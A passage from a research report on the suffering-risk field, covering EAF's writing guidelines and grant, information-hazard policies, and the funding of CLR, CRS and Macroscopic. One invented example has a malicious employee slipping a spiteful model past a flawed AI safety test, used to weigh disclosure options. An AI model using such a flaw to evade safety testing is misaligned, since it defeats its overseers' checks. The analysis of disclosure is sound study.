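Still, the two sides asked for different degrees of caution about their own dangerous ideas. A person who thinks that only a wonderful far future matters could also conclude that violence is justified. Beckstead asked longtermists to accompany their arguments with warnings against extremism, but he did not ask them to argue less often for an astronomically valuable future. EAF asked for both warnings and restraint in discussing its own side's dangerous ideas.

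The link between the guidelines and funding is better supported than Knutsson's suspicions about motives. EAF's guidelines listed better access to large donors among the expected benefits. In late 2019, EAF wrote that it expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and gave the Open Philanthropy grant as an example. EAF clearly thought the guidelines helped, though this does not show that they were a formal condition of the grant.

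Knutsson did not claim to have conclusive evidence for everything in his essay, and he did not accuse anyone at EAF of malicious intent. He thought Torges sincerely believed that this was the best way to help those who suffer. He published without first asking for comment, partly because he feared for his safety and partly because he did not expect honest answers.

### EAF's answers and admissions

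Knutsson questioned both organisations shortly afterwards. He asked Open Philanthropy whether the grant had depended on the guidelines and whether Beckstead had influenced their content. It replied that it had nothing to add to the grant page. *Message exchange with EAF* (Knutsson, 2019) reports that Torges first said he could not share further information, and then that EAF was not interested in engaging with Knutsson on the issue.

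The refusals were hard to reconcile with the organisations' stated commitment to openness. Open Philanthropy called openness a core value, and EAF said on its website that it strove for "full transparency". There may have been good reasons to keep individual conversations private, but a plain "no" to the question about conditions would not have revealed any of those conversations.

In December 2019, EAF published the guidelines, saying it agreed with community members who had asked for this. It also admitted that it had not sought feedback systematically enough, which had left some people in its network dissatisfied, and that it should have published the full text sooner. EAF had intended only to describe the project in its year-end update.

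Publishing the guidelines resolved the objection that they were secret, at least from then on. Anyone could check whether an essay followed them and decide how much weight to give its references. But EAF did not explain in its admissions how the guidelines and the grant had come about, which was what Knutsson most wanted to know.

### Was the trade fair?

One reader of EAF's plans raised a different objection. Longtermists who value happiness and suffering equally should already want to prevent futures full of suffering, so they gave up little by mentioning such futures. But suffering-focused writers had to weaken the case for their own values, so someone who mainly wanted to spread those values could see the agreement as a loss.

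This is Ord's problem of counterfactual trust. In the earlier example, the suffering-focused group gained 6 units when the others wrote about terrible futures and lost 2 by toning down its pessimism. Let q be the probability that the others would have written about them anyway. The trade then brings the suffering-focused group

6(1 − q) − 2,

which is positive only if q is below two-thirds. If q is 80 percent, the group loses 0.8 units by agreeing. The other group gains even more than before, since it gives up less.

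Five years earlier, the Center on Long-Term Risk had published an essay by Tomasik warning that it can be difficult to tell whether a large organisation has changed its policy because of a deal or would have done so anyway. EAF's influence on particular texts is some evidence of a real change, because the writers might not otherwise have asked a suffering-focused organisation for comments. It is harder to know how much those comments changed the texts.

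EAF replied that the two documents were fairly similar, because both asked writers to mention moral uncertainty and to include arguments that mattered to the other side. It also thought that balanced arguments would persuade more people in the effective altruism community. Its recent workshops and drafts had attracted much more interest from that community than its earlier writing on suffering-focused ethics. It said most of the people it had consulted supported the guidelines.

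After EAF published the guidelines, the same reader accepted that the deal might be fair but still saw a difference between the two sides. EAF's writers were supposed to present arguments against their own moral views, whereas Beckstead's were mostly supposed to discuss practical problems. This comparison seems right, although Beckstead also asked his readers to state their moral assumptions. His document does not mention negative utilitarianism or the Asymmetry by name.

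The difference is less surprising if compromises reflect each side's power, as Tomasik thought. EAF was a small organisation, while the other side included a major funder and several of the best-known longtermist writers. The grant may also have made up for unequal concessions. Ord describes how a side payment, such as a donation to the other party's preferred charity, can even out a moral trade. If the grant did this, the deal was fairer to EAF than the guidelines alone suggest, but Knutsson's complaint is also more serious, because part of the money was payment for changing what people wrote.

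EAF received the grant, but it also asked people who received nothing to show restraint. It acknowledged that it could not speak for everyone with suffering-focused views, but told them that the other side's cooperation would depend partly on what they did. The guidelines also restricted some people more than others. By EAF's own account, many researchers expected a very good future, and they could follow the guidelines without giving up much, while a convinced pessimist had to keep quiet about a central belief.

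Readers who were not part of the agreement also lose out when writers avoid an argument, because they miss the chance to examine it. A request to describe extinction responsibly deprives them of very little, but the recommendation not to mention that the future could be bad overall deprives them of more, especially in academic philosophy, where people expect authors to follow an argument to its conclusion.

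### After the planned review

EAF said it would reassess the guidelines at the end of 2020 and adjust them or, in the worst case, discontinue them. There seems to be no public account of the outcome and no announcement that either set of guidelines has ended. EAF closed in 2025, so its guidelines probably now apply only where the Center on Long-Term Risk or individual writers choose to follow them.

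Suffering-focused philosophers have continued to argue for their views in public. The Center for Reducing Suffering's 2023 essay collection defends giving priority to extreme suffering and replies to *The Worseness of Nonexistence*, one of the texts that EAF had suggested citing for the opposing view. The collection also includes an essay on why altruists should be cooperative, so its contributors evidently did not see cooperation as a reason to stop defending their moral views.

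## What suffering-risk researchers hold back from publication

The 2019 guidelines recommended that people write more carefully about a bad future. Researchers also keep some of their work on s-risks private, partly because they fear it could be an information hazard. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined this as a risk of harm from spreading true information. He listed many kinds of hazard but didn't try to estimate how common or serious they are, so researchers can use his list to identify possible hazards but not to decide when to withhold information.

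### How true information could do harm

A published idea could help someone who wants to cause suffering. Bostrom distinguishes hazardous data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, from hazardous ideas, which a capable person can work out in detail without further help. S-risk research contains little dangerous data because most of the AI systems it concerns don't exist yet. The worry is about ideas, which are harder to protect because anyone who has heard one can repeat it.

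Drawing attention to an idea can be dangerous even if it is already public. Suppose a malicious person has 1,000 options, only one of which would work, and has time to examine 20. A random search has a 2 percent chance of finding the one that works. If experts publish a list of the 40 options that worry them most, and the one that works is among them, searching the list at random raises the chance to 50 percent. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) may have had this in mind when it warned that making s-risks more prominent could be harmful.

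People or AI systems that reason about acausal trade, the hypothetical cooperation between agents that cannot communicate, could make serious mistakes that they would have avoided by leaving the subject alone. Someone who only partly understands an argument about distant agents may be worse off than someone who has never heard it. Bostrom uses blackmail, which only works on a victim who knows about it, as an everyday example of how knowledge can put someone at a disadvantage. Mistakes about distant agents are also hard to correct, because those agents never reply.

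Some material is distressing to read. Bostrom points out that a vivid description can set off mental processes that a dry account of the same event would not. Writers can reduce this hazard without withholding any findings by using vivid descriptions sparingly, as the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) had already asked them to do.

Publication could also hurt the field's reputation. Serious academics may avoid a topic that attracts cranks because working on it makes them look unreliable, which leaves important questions unstudied. An eccentric essay on s-risks could put off the AI researchers CLR wants to work with. But this is a weak argument for secrecy, because keeping theories secret may look even stranger than publishing odd ones.

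### What stays private

In 2019 EAF gave nine internal articles and working papers to participants in its research workshops. It also ran an online workspace for researchers. People who wanted to comment on internal drafts could write to Torges, EAF's co-executive director.

Later appeals also shared some ideas only on request. A former CLR researcher who urged AI alignment researchers to look for ways to reduce s-risks listed some broad directions on a public forum, but readers had to get in touch to see more of the group's preliminary ideas.

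Much of CLR's research on when and how to intervene was still unpublished at the end of 2025. CLR had written its summaries of earlier work on acausal trade for collaborators studying the same subject.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) does not give information hazards as the reason for not publishing in its review of that year, and there are more ordinary explanations. It described its experiments on spite as "not yet published", which suggests that it intended to publish them, and it had fallen behind on writing up other results before. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the missing work CLR considers dangerous and how much is unfinished.

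The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) publishes much of its work on language models. Its *Summer Update 2026* lists several publications on personas, including one about a confounding factor in results on inoculation prompting. CLR has also published some conceptual work. In a 2026 post on safe Pareto improvements, it argues that researchers should stop assuming that bargaining agents play an equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is the best response to the others'.

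Neither the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) nor the Center for Reducing Suffering seems to have published a policy on what to withhold. In December 2021, CLR promised to be "as transparent as possible" about its activities. Its current transparency page includes publishing research among the charity's purposes, but doesn't explain how staff decide that something is too risky to publish.

Some other AI safety organisations have been more explicit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had openly abandoned the norm of publishing everything. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* distinguishes secret, private and public information. It forbids staff to put private information in papers or forum posts, and advises them to use the "private" category sparingly. Outsiders can criticise a written policy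 without seeing the information it protects, although having one does not guarantee good decisions.

### Open books and courses

The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) works more openly. It gives away books, runs a fellowship, and has promoted a podcast interview with Baumann about s-risks. In 2024 it updated its public list of open research questions and added audio versions of its research to its website.

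The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) and the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) may agree about secrecy. CRS mostly writes about ethics, broad types of s-risk and general strategy, which would be of little use to a malicious reader. CLR also teaches newcomers, through its Foundations Course and its public beginner's guide. Both evidently think it is safe for people to know what s-risks are.

Suffering-risk researchers seem to differ about publicity, but the difference may be smaller than it looks. The Center for Reducing Suffering gives away Baumann's book *Avoiding the Worst*, but he wrote it mainly for longtermist effective altruists, who are much more likely to want to prevent s-risks than to cause them.

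### Whether to publish one finding

Suppose researchers discover that a safety test used by several AI companies often fails to detect spite. A malicious employee could use the flaw to get a spiteful model past the test, while the companies could use it to improve the test. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) suggests asking how much a finding would help good and bad actors, and then disclosing it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones.

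The researchers must also consider whether malicious people would find the flaw anyway. According to Lewis and colleagues, secrecy achieves little against a few highly sophisticated adversaries, who probably already know anything that is easy to discover. It is more useful against large numbers of unsophisticated ones, because many of them would never have found even an easy idea by themselves.

*ASI Already Knows About Torture*, a forum post defending open discussion of s-risks, argues that an artificial superintelligence would not need humans to give it the idea of making threats, because the idea is obvious and thousands of years old. This is convincing for a superintelligence and for the general idea, but less so for a human sadist who reads about a specific weakness, or for a less capable AI whose behaviour depends heavily on its training text.

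The researchers might compare their options as in this example, which uses invented numbers. If malicious people learn of the flaw and nobody fixes it, they cause 10 units of harm. If the researchers tell only the companies, a fix prevents 80 percent of that harm, but the secret may leak, which makes malicious people five percentage points more likely to learn of the flaw. If the researchers publish, malicious people are certain to learn of it, but outside critics help improve the fix, so it prevents 90 percent of the harm. The table shows the expected harm.

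| What the researchers do | 60% chance that malicious people find the flaw by themselves | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Tell nobody | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Tell only the companies | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Publish | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If malicious people would probably find the flaw anyway, publishing is slightly better than telling only the companies (an expected harm of 1 × 10 × 0.1 = 1, compared with 0.65 × 10 × 0.2 = 1.3). If they probably wouldn't, telling only the companies is clearly best. Telling nobody is never the best option, because the flaw can be fixed. If it couldn't be, any disclosure would only make harm more likely, so the case for secrecy is strongest for ideas about threats that nobody knows how to defend against.

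The case for withholding a finding assumes that the finding is correct, but secrecy makes errors harder to discover. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence so that nobody could use it to make a weapon, which also limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories later examined the bacteria, their results contradicted the original findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins. Secrecy had probably prolonged the false alarm. An error about how a future superintelligence would behave could last even longer, because nobody can test the claim yet.

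Secrecy also makes it harder to recruit people and earn trust. Talented newcomers can't judge whether they would be good at solving problems they can't see. A company might refuse to change its safety test if the researchers won't show it their evidence.

Researchers have options between silence and full publication. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* recommends that AI companies set up review boards and store sensitive findings in private, time-stamped repositories. A time stamp would let researchers prove later that they had a result first, so they would lose less credit by waiting. In computer security, researchers often warn the software's maker first and publish later if they get no reply. This would suit the flawed safety test, but not an idea about distant agents, because no manufacturer could fix that problem.

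Lewis and colleagues recommend thinking about the hazards before the research begins, because a public dispute over whether to release a result also draws attention to it. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a memoir he calls rather dull, which became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

### When the least cautious person decides

One group's restraint achieves little if another group has the same idea and publishes it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes this problem for people who all want to do good. If any of them can publish alone, whoever is most optimistic about publishing in effect decides for everyone, and that person is likely to be too optimistic.

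In their model, each person's estimate of the value of publishing is the true value plus a random error. Suppose the true value is −1, so publishing would do harm, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16 percent chance of wrongly concluding that publishing would do good. The chance that at least one of N people does so is

1 − 0.84^N.

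This is about 50 percent for four people and 82 percent for ten, although nobody in the model is selfish or biased.

People can correct for this by publishing only if the benefits seem to exceed the harms by a wide margin. If good and bad findings are equally common, the best margin for four people is about 1. The chance that one of them publishes the harmful finding then falls from 50 to 9 percent, while a finding with a true value of +1 still gets published 94 percent of the time. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that rational people partly make this correction on their own, but would do far better by majority vote.

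Bostrom and colleagues also recommend voting or, if that is impossible, imagining how a vote would turn out. They note that discussing the decision first could spread the dangerous information.

*ASI Already Knows About Torture* led to a dispute over whether it should have been published. One commenter thought its arguments had some merit but objected to publishing them before talking privately to people who were more worried, since it is easier to hold something back than to retract it later. The commenter also suspected that public debates lean towards openness, because cautious people can't fully explain their reasons without spreading the ideas that worry them. The post's author replied that private conversations had not produced a convincing counterargument.

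The unilateralist's curse implies that the author should have given more weight to others' disagreement, even without a convincing argument from them. But the same advice could silence people who are right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have objected. They concede that unpopular initiatives by individuals have often led to progress, but reply that people may remember the successes better, and that earlier generations may have been too deferential for other reasons. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses their concession against their proposal.

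The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block a decision. Suppose ten people must all agree before a group releases a finding with a true value of +1. If each has a 16 percent chance of wrongly objecting, the group will block this useful finding 82 percent of the time. CLR hasn't said whether its staff need unanimous agreement. Even a majority vote could lean towards secrecy if private drafts go mostly to people whom cautious colleagues trust.

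### What outsiders cannot check

In an essay on biological risks, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish complain that people can end a discussion by saying "Info hazard!" without giving reasons, since the reasons might be hazardous too. S-risk researchers can run into the same problem. If they say an idea is too dangerous to explain, a critic can't tell whether their fear is well-founded or exaggerated.

Withholding research is especially awkward for the Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR) work on strategic readiness. CLR wrote in its *Summer Update 2025* that many intuitive ways to reduce s-risks backfire, and doubts about whether anyone can tell which ones work led Clifton to resign as director. CLR could publish its general methods for judging interventions, leaving out any dangerous examples, so that outside philosophers and decision theorists could check the methods. They would hardly help anyone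 who wants to cause suffering.

Donors also struggle to judge unpublished research. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) included testimonials from people with "a lot of context" on its work in its appeal for 2023. These are useful, but the people who know the research best are likely to share CLR's outlook. CLR could let a few sceptics read the unpublished work and publish their verdict without revealing its contents. Donors would still have to trust the sceptics, but they wouldn't have to rely only on the judgement of CLR and its friends.

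### Is there evidence of harm?

There seems to be no public evidence that anyone has used s-risk research to cause harm, or that withholding it has prevented any. *ASI Already Knows About Torture* gives no example of either, and neither does the commenter who urged caution. The fears could still be justified, because the AI systems that could cause astronomical suffering do not exist yet and successful secrecy would leave little trace.

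Biology provides more evidence. Lewis and colleagues report that American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start its own programme, and that Japan became interested in biological weapons after other countries publicly renounced them. But publicity has also helped defenders. In 2001 Australian researchers published a way to modify mousepox so that it could kill vaccinated mice. Some experts credit the paper with prompting work on drugs against smallpox, a related virus.

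These cases show that publicity can give dangerous people ideas, at least if they are already looking for weapons and can develop them. Hardly anyone could carry out an astronomical threat today, so publishing an idea for one poses much less immediate danger. But the idea will still be available when AI systems are more powerful.

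## Who pays for suffering-risk work

Donors gave CLR about £8.7 million between July 2021 and the end of 2024, although they cannot read all of the charity's research. Nearly all of the money came as grants from foundations and partner organisations.

### What the work costs

The table distinguishes between spending (what an organisation spent in a given period), budgets (what it planned to spend), and fundraising targets (what it still hoped to get from donors). Its figures for CLR's spending from 2021 onwards come from CLR's audited accounts, which match the Charity Commission's *Financial history CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK*.

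| Period | Organisation | Spending | Budget | Fundraising target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | FRI | 0 | – | – |
| 2014 | FRI | $28,422 | – | – |
| 2020 | EAF | – | $994,000 | – |
| July 2021 to December 2022 | CLR | £1,720,947 | – | – |
| 2023 | CLR | £2,007,736 | – | – |
| 2024 | CLR | £2,355,759 | £2,263,719 (median) to £2,969,798, without the CLR Fund | – |
| 2026 | CLR | – | – | $400,000 |
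| 2026 | CRS | – | – | $200,000 |

FRI's finances from 2015 to 2021 are hard to trace because it was then part of a larger organisation, EAF. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, FRI's costs were included in an item called "EAF core" from 2018. EAF's 2020 budget was meant to pay for 7.4 full-time staff.

CLR's first accounts cover almost 18 months, but it only took over the work from EAF around the end of 2021, so most of the £1.72 million probably paid for a single year. CLR published its plans for 2024 in both pounds and dollars, and the dollar figures in its *Budget* imply a rate of about $1.26 to the pound. At that rate, it spent almost $3 million in 2024, about a hundred times what FRI had spent ten years earlier.

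The rise since 2022 does not mean that the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) did more research. The next table uses CLR's *Annual report and financial statements* (2022) and its next two annual reports. "Premises" combines rent and maintenance, repairs owed to the landlord, and depreciation of office improvements.

| | July 2021 to December 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £3.38m | £3.04m | £2.31m |
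| Spending | £1.72m | £2.01m | £2.36m |
| of which staff | £0.88m | £0.94m | £0.86m |
| of which premises | £0.27m | £0.72m | £0.97m |
| Cash at the end of the period | £0.91m | £2.07m | £2.52m |

In 2024, CLR spent more on premises than on staff. Excluding premises, it spent £1.45 million in the first period, £1.29 million in 2023 and £1.38 million in 2024, so the growth in its total spending came from premises.

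CLR spent about £567,000 improving a leased London office that it left in 2024. It paid for the improvements in the first period but spread the cost over the following years in its accounts, so part of its later reported spending used no cash. The decision looks expensive in hindsight, since the improvements cost more than three times as much as all the grants CLR itself made to outside researchers in 2023 and 2024. Its remaining lease commitments fell from £417,047 at the end of 2023 to £57,600 a year later, so it could spend much less in 2025 without cutting any research.

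The plan for 2024 shows the same pattern. That year's *Budget* from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) gave median projections of £1.26 million for employees and £324,000 for the office. CLR spent about £857,000 on staff and £602,000 on rent and maintenance alone. Total spending, excluding the CLR Fund, was within about 2 percent of the median projection. The categories in the budget and the accounts may not match exactly.

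### The shortfall of 2023

The Center on Long-Term Risk cut its budget sharply for 2023 because of a funding shortfall. Planned gross salaries fell by about a third, from £1,068,070 in its *Budget* for 2022 to £718,366 in its *Budget* for 2023. Staff took voluntary pay cuts during this period.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) finished 2023 with a surplus of just over £1 million. It had budgeted for £2.06 million in donations and grants, including £160,000 for the CLR Fund, but its income was £3.04 million. Staff costs that year, including taxes and pensions, were about £937,000, more than the planned £809,000.

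The shortfall was still real when CLR made its plans. Its first accounts show a surplus of £1.65 million, but about a third of this was in office improvements and equipment, which could not be spent on salaries. At the end of 2022, CLR had £914,000 in the bank, but it owed £108,000 and could use another £119,000 only for grants to others. The remaining £688,000 would have lasted about five months at the rate of spending in its first accounts, if most of that spending fell in 2022, so CLR had to plan for the money it could count on, even if more arrived later.

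The cut was also smaller than the budgets suggested. CLR had never spent as much on salaries as it had planned for 2022, so its actual staff costs rose slightly between the first period and 2023. The harm probably came from lost hiring and from the uncertainty for staff deciding whether to stay.

### Who the donors are

CLR names four institutional funders. One is Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit with close ties to CLR. Another is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which made the $1 million grant to EAF in 2019. The other two are the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term future, and Community Foundation Ireland, which passes on money on behalf of other donors.

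An older version of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)'s list mentioned the other three but not Macroscopic. CLR dated that page December 2021, although the page already included plans for 2024. CLR did disclose its relationship with Macroscopic in its accounts, where fewer people are likely to look.

Individuals also give to CLR, but it is hard to tell how much. Direct donations were £8,904 in 2023, compared with about £3 million in grants. They rose to £172,252 in 2024, less than a tenth of income. However, many supporters gave through EAF and its sister organisations in Germany and the United States. CLR probably recorded the money EAF passed on as grants, so these figures understate what individuals gave.

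The Center for Reducing Suffering is funded entirely by individual donors. It wanted $200,000 for 2026, the first $100,000 of which was to keep its key staff. The full amount would pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff, a larger fellowship and more events. It was also looking for outside funding it could apply for. Many small donors are less likely to stop giving all at once than one large funder, but an organization with such a small budget could not easily absorb a year of low donations.

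### How much the largest funder gives

CLR's accounts include a total for "related parties", meaning people or organisations with close ties to the charity, such as a foundation that one of its trustees runs. The accounts do not identify the largest funder or its share of CLR's funding.

| | July 2021 to December 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From related parties | £2,731,439 | £1,631,234 | £471,584 |
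| Share of total income | 81% | 54% | 20% |

Macroscopic may well account for much of this money. Ruairi Donnelly, one of its founders, chaired CLR's board until 3 July 2023 (Center on Long-Term Risk, *Annual report and financial statements*, 2023). But CLR also listed its dealings with EAF under related parties, so the totals could include donations that EAF had collected from many people. The percentages are therefore upper limits on what any one related funder gave, not estimates of Macroscopic's share.

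The fall from 81 to 20 percent may only reflect a change in who counted as related, rather than many new donors. After Donnelly left the board, CLR may have stopped counting Macroscopic's grants as related, even if they were as large as before. One unrelated funder could have provided most of CLR's income in 2024.

CLR's income in 2024 also included one-off transfers of donations from EAF, which began to close down that year, according to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2024). CLR's income fell by almost a quarter despite these transfers.

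### Where Macroscopic's money came from

Macroscopic began in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research, became Polaris Ventures in July 2022 and took its present name in early 2025. It funds the s-risk organisation CLR, which has also advised it on grants. Clifton took a job at Macroscopic when he resigned as CLR's director.

Much of the foundation's early wealth came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. Donnelly had been one of the first employees of Alameda Research, a trading firm founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, and became chief of staff at FTX when it opened in 2019. FTX let early employees buy its digital coin, FTT, for 5 cents, weeks before the public could buy it at an initial price of $1. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, Donnelly asked to have $562,000 of his salary converted into about 11.2 million FTT. At his request, FTX sent the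 coins to the foundation.

According to CryptoPotato, a cryptocurrency news site, *The Wall Street Journal* cited unnamed people familiar with the matter in reporting that this transfer was the source of most of the foundation's wealth. CryptoSlate, another cryptocurrency news site, put the foundation's proceeds at $150 million in *Former FTX exec’s charity seeks to claw back $30M in funds*. It wrote that the coins sold for $1 each, but at that price 11.2 million coins would have brought in only $11.2 million. Proceeds of $150 million would require an average price of about $13. CryptoSlate also reported that $30 million of the foundation's money was stuck in its account at the bankrupt exchange, but this amount is unconfirmed.

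Donnelly's lawyer told the newspaper that Donnelly had done nothing wrong and that nobody had accused him of misconduct. The lawyer said the coins were payment for unpaid wages and "were not FTX's funds", according to Mintz's *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Employee Token Prices*. Mintz is the lawyer's firm, so this is one side's account. None of these reports shows that the foundation's money came from FTX's customers.

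According to successive versions of its EA Forum entry, the foundation had assets of about $45 million in late 2020, $350 million in May 2021, $550 million that September and $200 million in July 2022. Most of the $550 million was in assets that are hard to sell quickly. Changes in the price of FTT probably explain part of these swings, but the foundation had other investments too.

One of these was Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The foundation invested in the company's first two large funding rounds, the Series A and the Series B. StartupIntros' *Center for Emerging Risk Research*, an entry in a database of start-up deals, lists the foundation among the investors in the Series B, which raised $580 million in April 2022 with Bankman-Fried as lead investor. The size of the foundation's stakes does not seem to be public. Anthropic has grown enormously since then, so the stakes may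 now be worth far more than they cost.

### What Macroscopic supports

According to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*, the foundation's academic programme in 2022 covered artificial intelligence, decision theory, game theory, population ethics, peace and conflict studies, and research on which causes deserve priority.

By April 2026 the focus was narrower and more practical. EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* names three aims:

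- reducing existential risks from conflict, for instance through cooperative AI
- preventing catastrophic misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people, for instance through better information security or control over computing power
- improving the welfare of AI systems.

These aims closely match the main concerns of s-risk research, and the entry recommends Althaus and Baumann's essay on malevolent actors. But the entry uses the term "existential risks", and someone who has never heard of s-risks could support all three aims.

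Macroscopic describes its work more broadly in *Macroscopic Ventures*, its page on the nonprofit jobs website Idealist, which adds animal welfare, AI governance and policy. The page also mentions a team of 14 people and up to $100 million a year in grants and investments. Macroscopic hopes to get the invested money back, so only the grants are given away. They came to about $30 million in 2025.

### Why a rich funder has not made the field rich

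That was about ten times what CLR spent in 2024 and about 50 times the $600,000 that CLR and CRS together sought for 2026. Yet both asked the public for donations, and CRS reported no institutional funding.

One explanation is that Macroscopic can pursue its aims through other groups, including universities, which can offer careers and credentials that a charity with nine staff cannot. In 2021 it committed $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University for a laboratory led by Conitzer, who had helped formalise safe Pareto improvements. It has also supported the Institute for Law and AI and a New York University programme on the minds of animals and AI systems. It committed $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation, more than CLR's total income of about $11 million from July 2021 to the end of 2024.

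CLR may also have had little use for a much larger grant. At the end of 2024 it had more than a year's reserves, a director about to leave and a shrinking community programme. Without suitable people to hire, extra money would mostly have gone unspent. A funder who shares Clifton's doubts about whether anyone can predict the effects of s-risk work has no reason to assume that doubling that work would do twice as much good.

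A promise to cover every gap could also drive other donors away. If CLR needed $3 million and Macroscopic paid whatever others did not, a $10,000 donation to CLR would leave its budget unchanged and save Macroscopic $10,000, which it might spend on farm animals. Donors who want more s-risk research would then have little reason to contribute. A funder can avoid this by setting a fixed limit, but the organisation then has to raise the rest elsewhere.

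A foundation cannot treat its wealth on paper as money for grants. If it is worth $550 million in September and $200 million the following July, it cannot safely promise its grantees a fixed share of its assets.

### The CLR Fund

The CLR Fund supports people outside CLR. Donors can give to it separately, and CLR may use these donations only for grants. CLR's board appoints the committee that chooses the recipients, and two board members sit on it.

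Until EAF began to close, the fund could use two routes. CLR could make a grant itself or recommend that EAF make it.

| Period | Grants by CLR | Grants by EAF on CLR's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 to December 2022 | None | 9, worth $304,350 |
| 2023 | 3, worth £31,533 | 4, worth £63,900 |
| 2024 | 3, worth £128,874 | 4, worth £9,724 |

The table uses the amounts in the trustees' reports. The notes to the 2024 accounts give a different figure for CLR's own grants that year, £137,486, and CLR does not explain why.

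Some of the money paid for researchers' time. One academic used a grant to teach less and work more on cooperation between AI systems. An independent researcher received living expenses for a project on safe Pareto improvements. Others got help with travel, and a former summer fellow got help with a master's degree.

The fund could make the field less dependent on CLR as an employer, but it does little to spread funding decisions more widely. CLR's board appoints the people who choose the grantees, and the grantees often work on CLR's priorities. The fund is also small. At the end of 2024 it held £127,507, slightly less than it had granted that year.

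### Reserves, hiring and independence

A charity that depends on one funder needs larger reserves. If a funder who pays for a share s of its spending leaves, and its reserves would cover R months of all its spending, they will last

R/s months,

provided that the other donors continue and the charity does not cut costs. With a year's reserves, CLR could continue for 15 months after losing a funder who paid 80 percent, but for five years after losing one who paid 20 percent.

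The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)'s policy is to keep at least three months' operating costs in its own accounts, and at least six months' counting pledges and funds that partners hold for it. It has raised its target to 12 months and wanted to use part of the $400,000 for 2026 to maintain that level. This would protect it from another year like 2023, when it had to plan on much less money than it eventually received.

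Such a reserve makes hiring more expensive. If a new researcher costs $80,000 a year, CLR must raise $160,000 in the first year to pay the researcher and keep its reserves at 12 months. It wanted to hire up to five people in 2026, including a community coordinator. Five salaries at this rate would use up the whole $400,000, leaving nothing for the reserve or for the computing power it needs for its experiments on language models. CLR would have to find other income, hire fewer people, or let the reserve shrink, and a smaller reserve would make it harder to offer new staff a secure job.

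Dependence on a few funders can also influence what researchers study and say, and Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant was openly meant to do this. A funder does not have to make demands, because researchers can guess which projects it would like. There is no public evidence that Macroscopic has told CLR what to conclude, and CLR was working on conflict before Macroscopic adopted its present aims.

The personal ties are a different problem, because people who know each other's work so well are likely to share the same blind spots, even if they can make quick and informed decisions. From 2021 to 2023, a founder of the foundation led the board of a charity it paid, while the charity advised the foundation on other grants. CLR has a conflict-of-interest policy, and its trustees are unpaid. Such rules can keep a trustee out of a particular vote, but they are no substitute for the judgement of a sceptical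 outsider, which CLR especially needs because it keeps some of its research private.

Macroscopic, one of CLR's major funders, has invested in Anthropic, which creates another possible conflict of interest. CLR wants to make requests of AI companies, and some of these could be costly or embarrassing for Anthropic. The investment might instead give Macroscopic useful contacts at the company. CLR could reduce the concern by publishing how much each major funder gives, so that readers could judge how much funding it would risk by criticising a company that a funder partly owns.

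The Center for Reducing Suffering says that donations do not influence its aims and that it decides how to spend the money. With no institutional funder, it has less reason to avoid unpopular arguments for suffering-focused ethics. But its transparency page does not list donors' names or the sizes of their gifts, so a few wealthy individuals could be providing most of its income. It would then depend on them much as CLR depends on foundations.

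## Why the field stayed small

Few people work on suffering risks, even compared with the rest of AI safety, itself a small field. The usual estimate of fewer than 50 people worldwide comes from a profile of the problem that Benjamin Hilton wrote for 80,000 Hours in September 2022. The estimate is now four years old and covers only people who work explicitly on reducing suffering risks.

The two specialist organisations together list about 20 people. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has nine staff, six of them researchers, and four research affiliates. The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) lists seven people, including a consultant and a part-time contributor, plus two advisers.

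By contrast, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) puts the AI safety workforce at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. Its author looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made an intuitive guess. One commenter noticed that its figures for past years rose with each update, and suggested that the technical count might be 50 to 100 percent too low. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* gives a similar figure, around 1,000 people, for AI alignment and control.

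The same author had counted about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022, and *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a problem profile from around that time, estimated that 300 people were working directly on the issue. AI safety has therefore nearly tripled since 2022. CLR went from about 14 full-time equivalents at the end of 2021 to nine staff now, while CRS grew to only about five full-time equivalents. A full explanation has to cover both why the suffering-risk field is small and why it didn't grow when AI safety did. A constant factor, such as a common human reluctance to think about suffering, might explain the first but not the second.

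### Do too few people have the right values?

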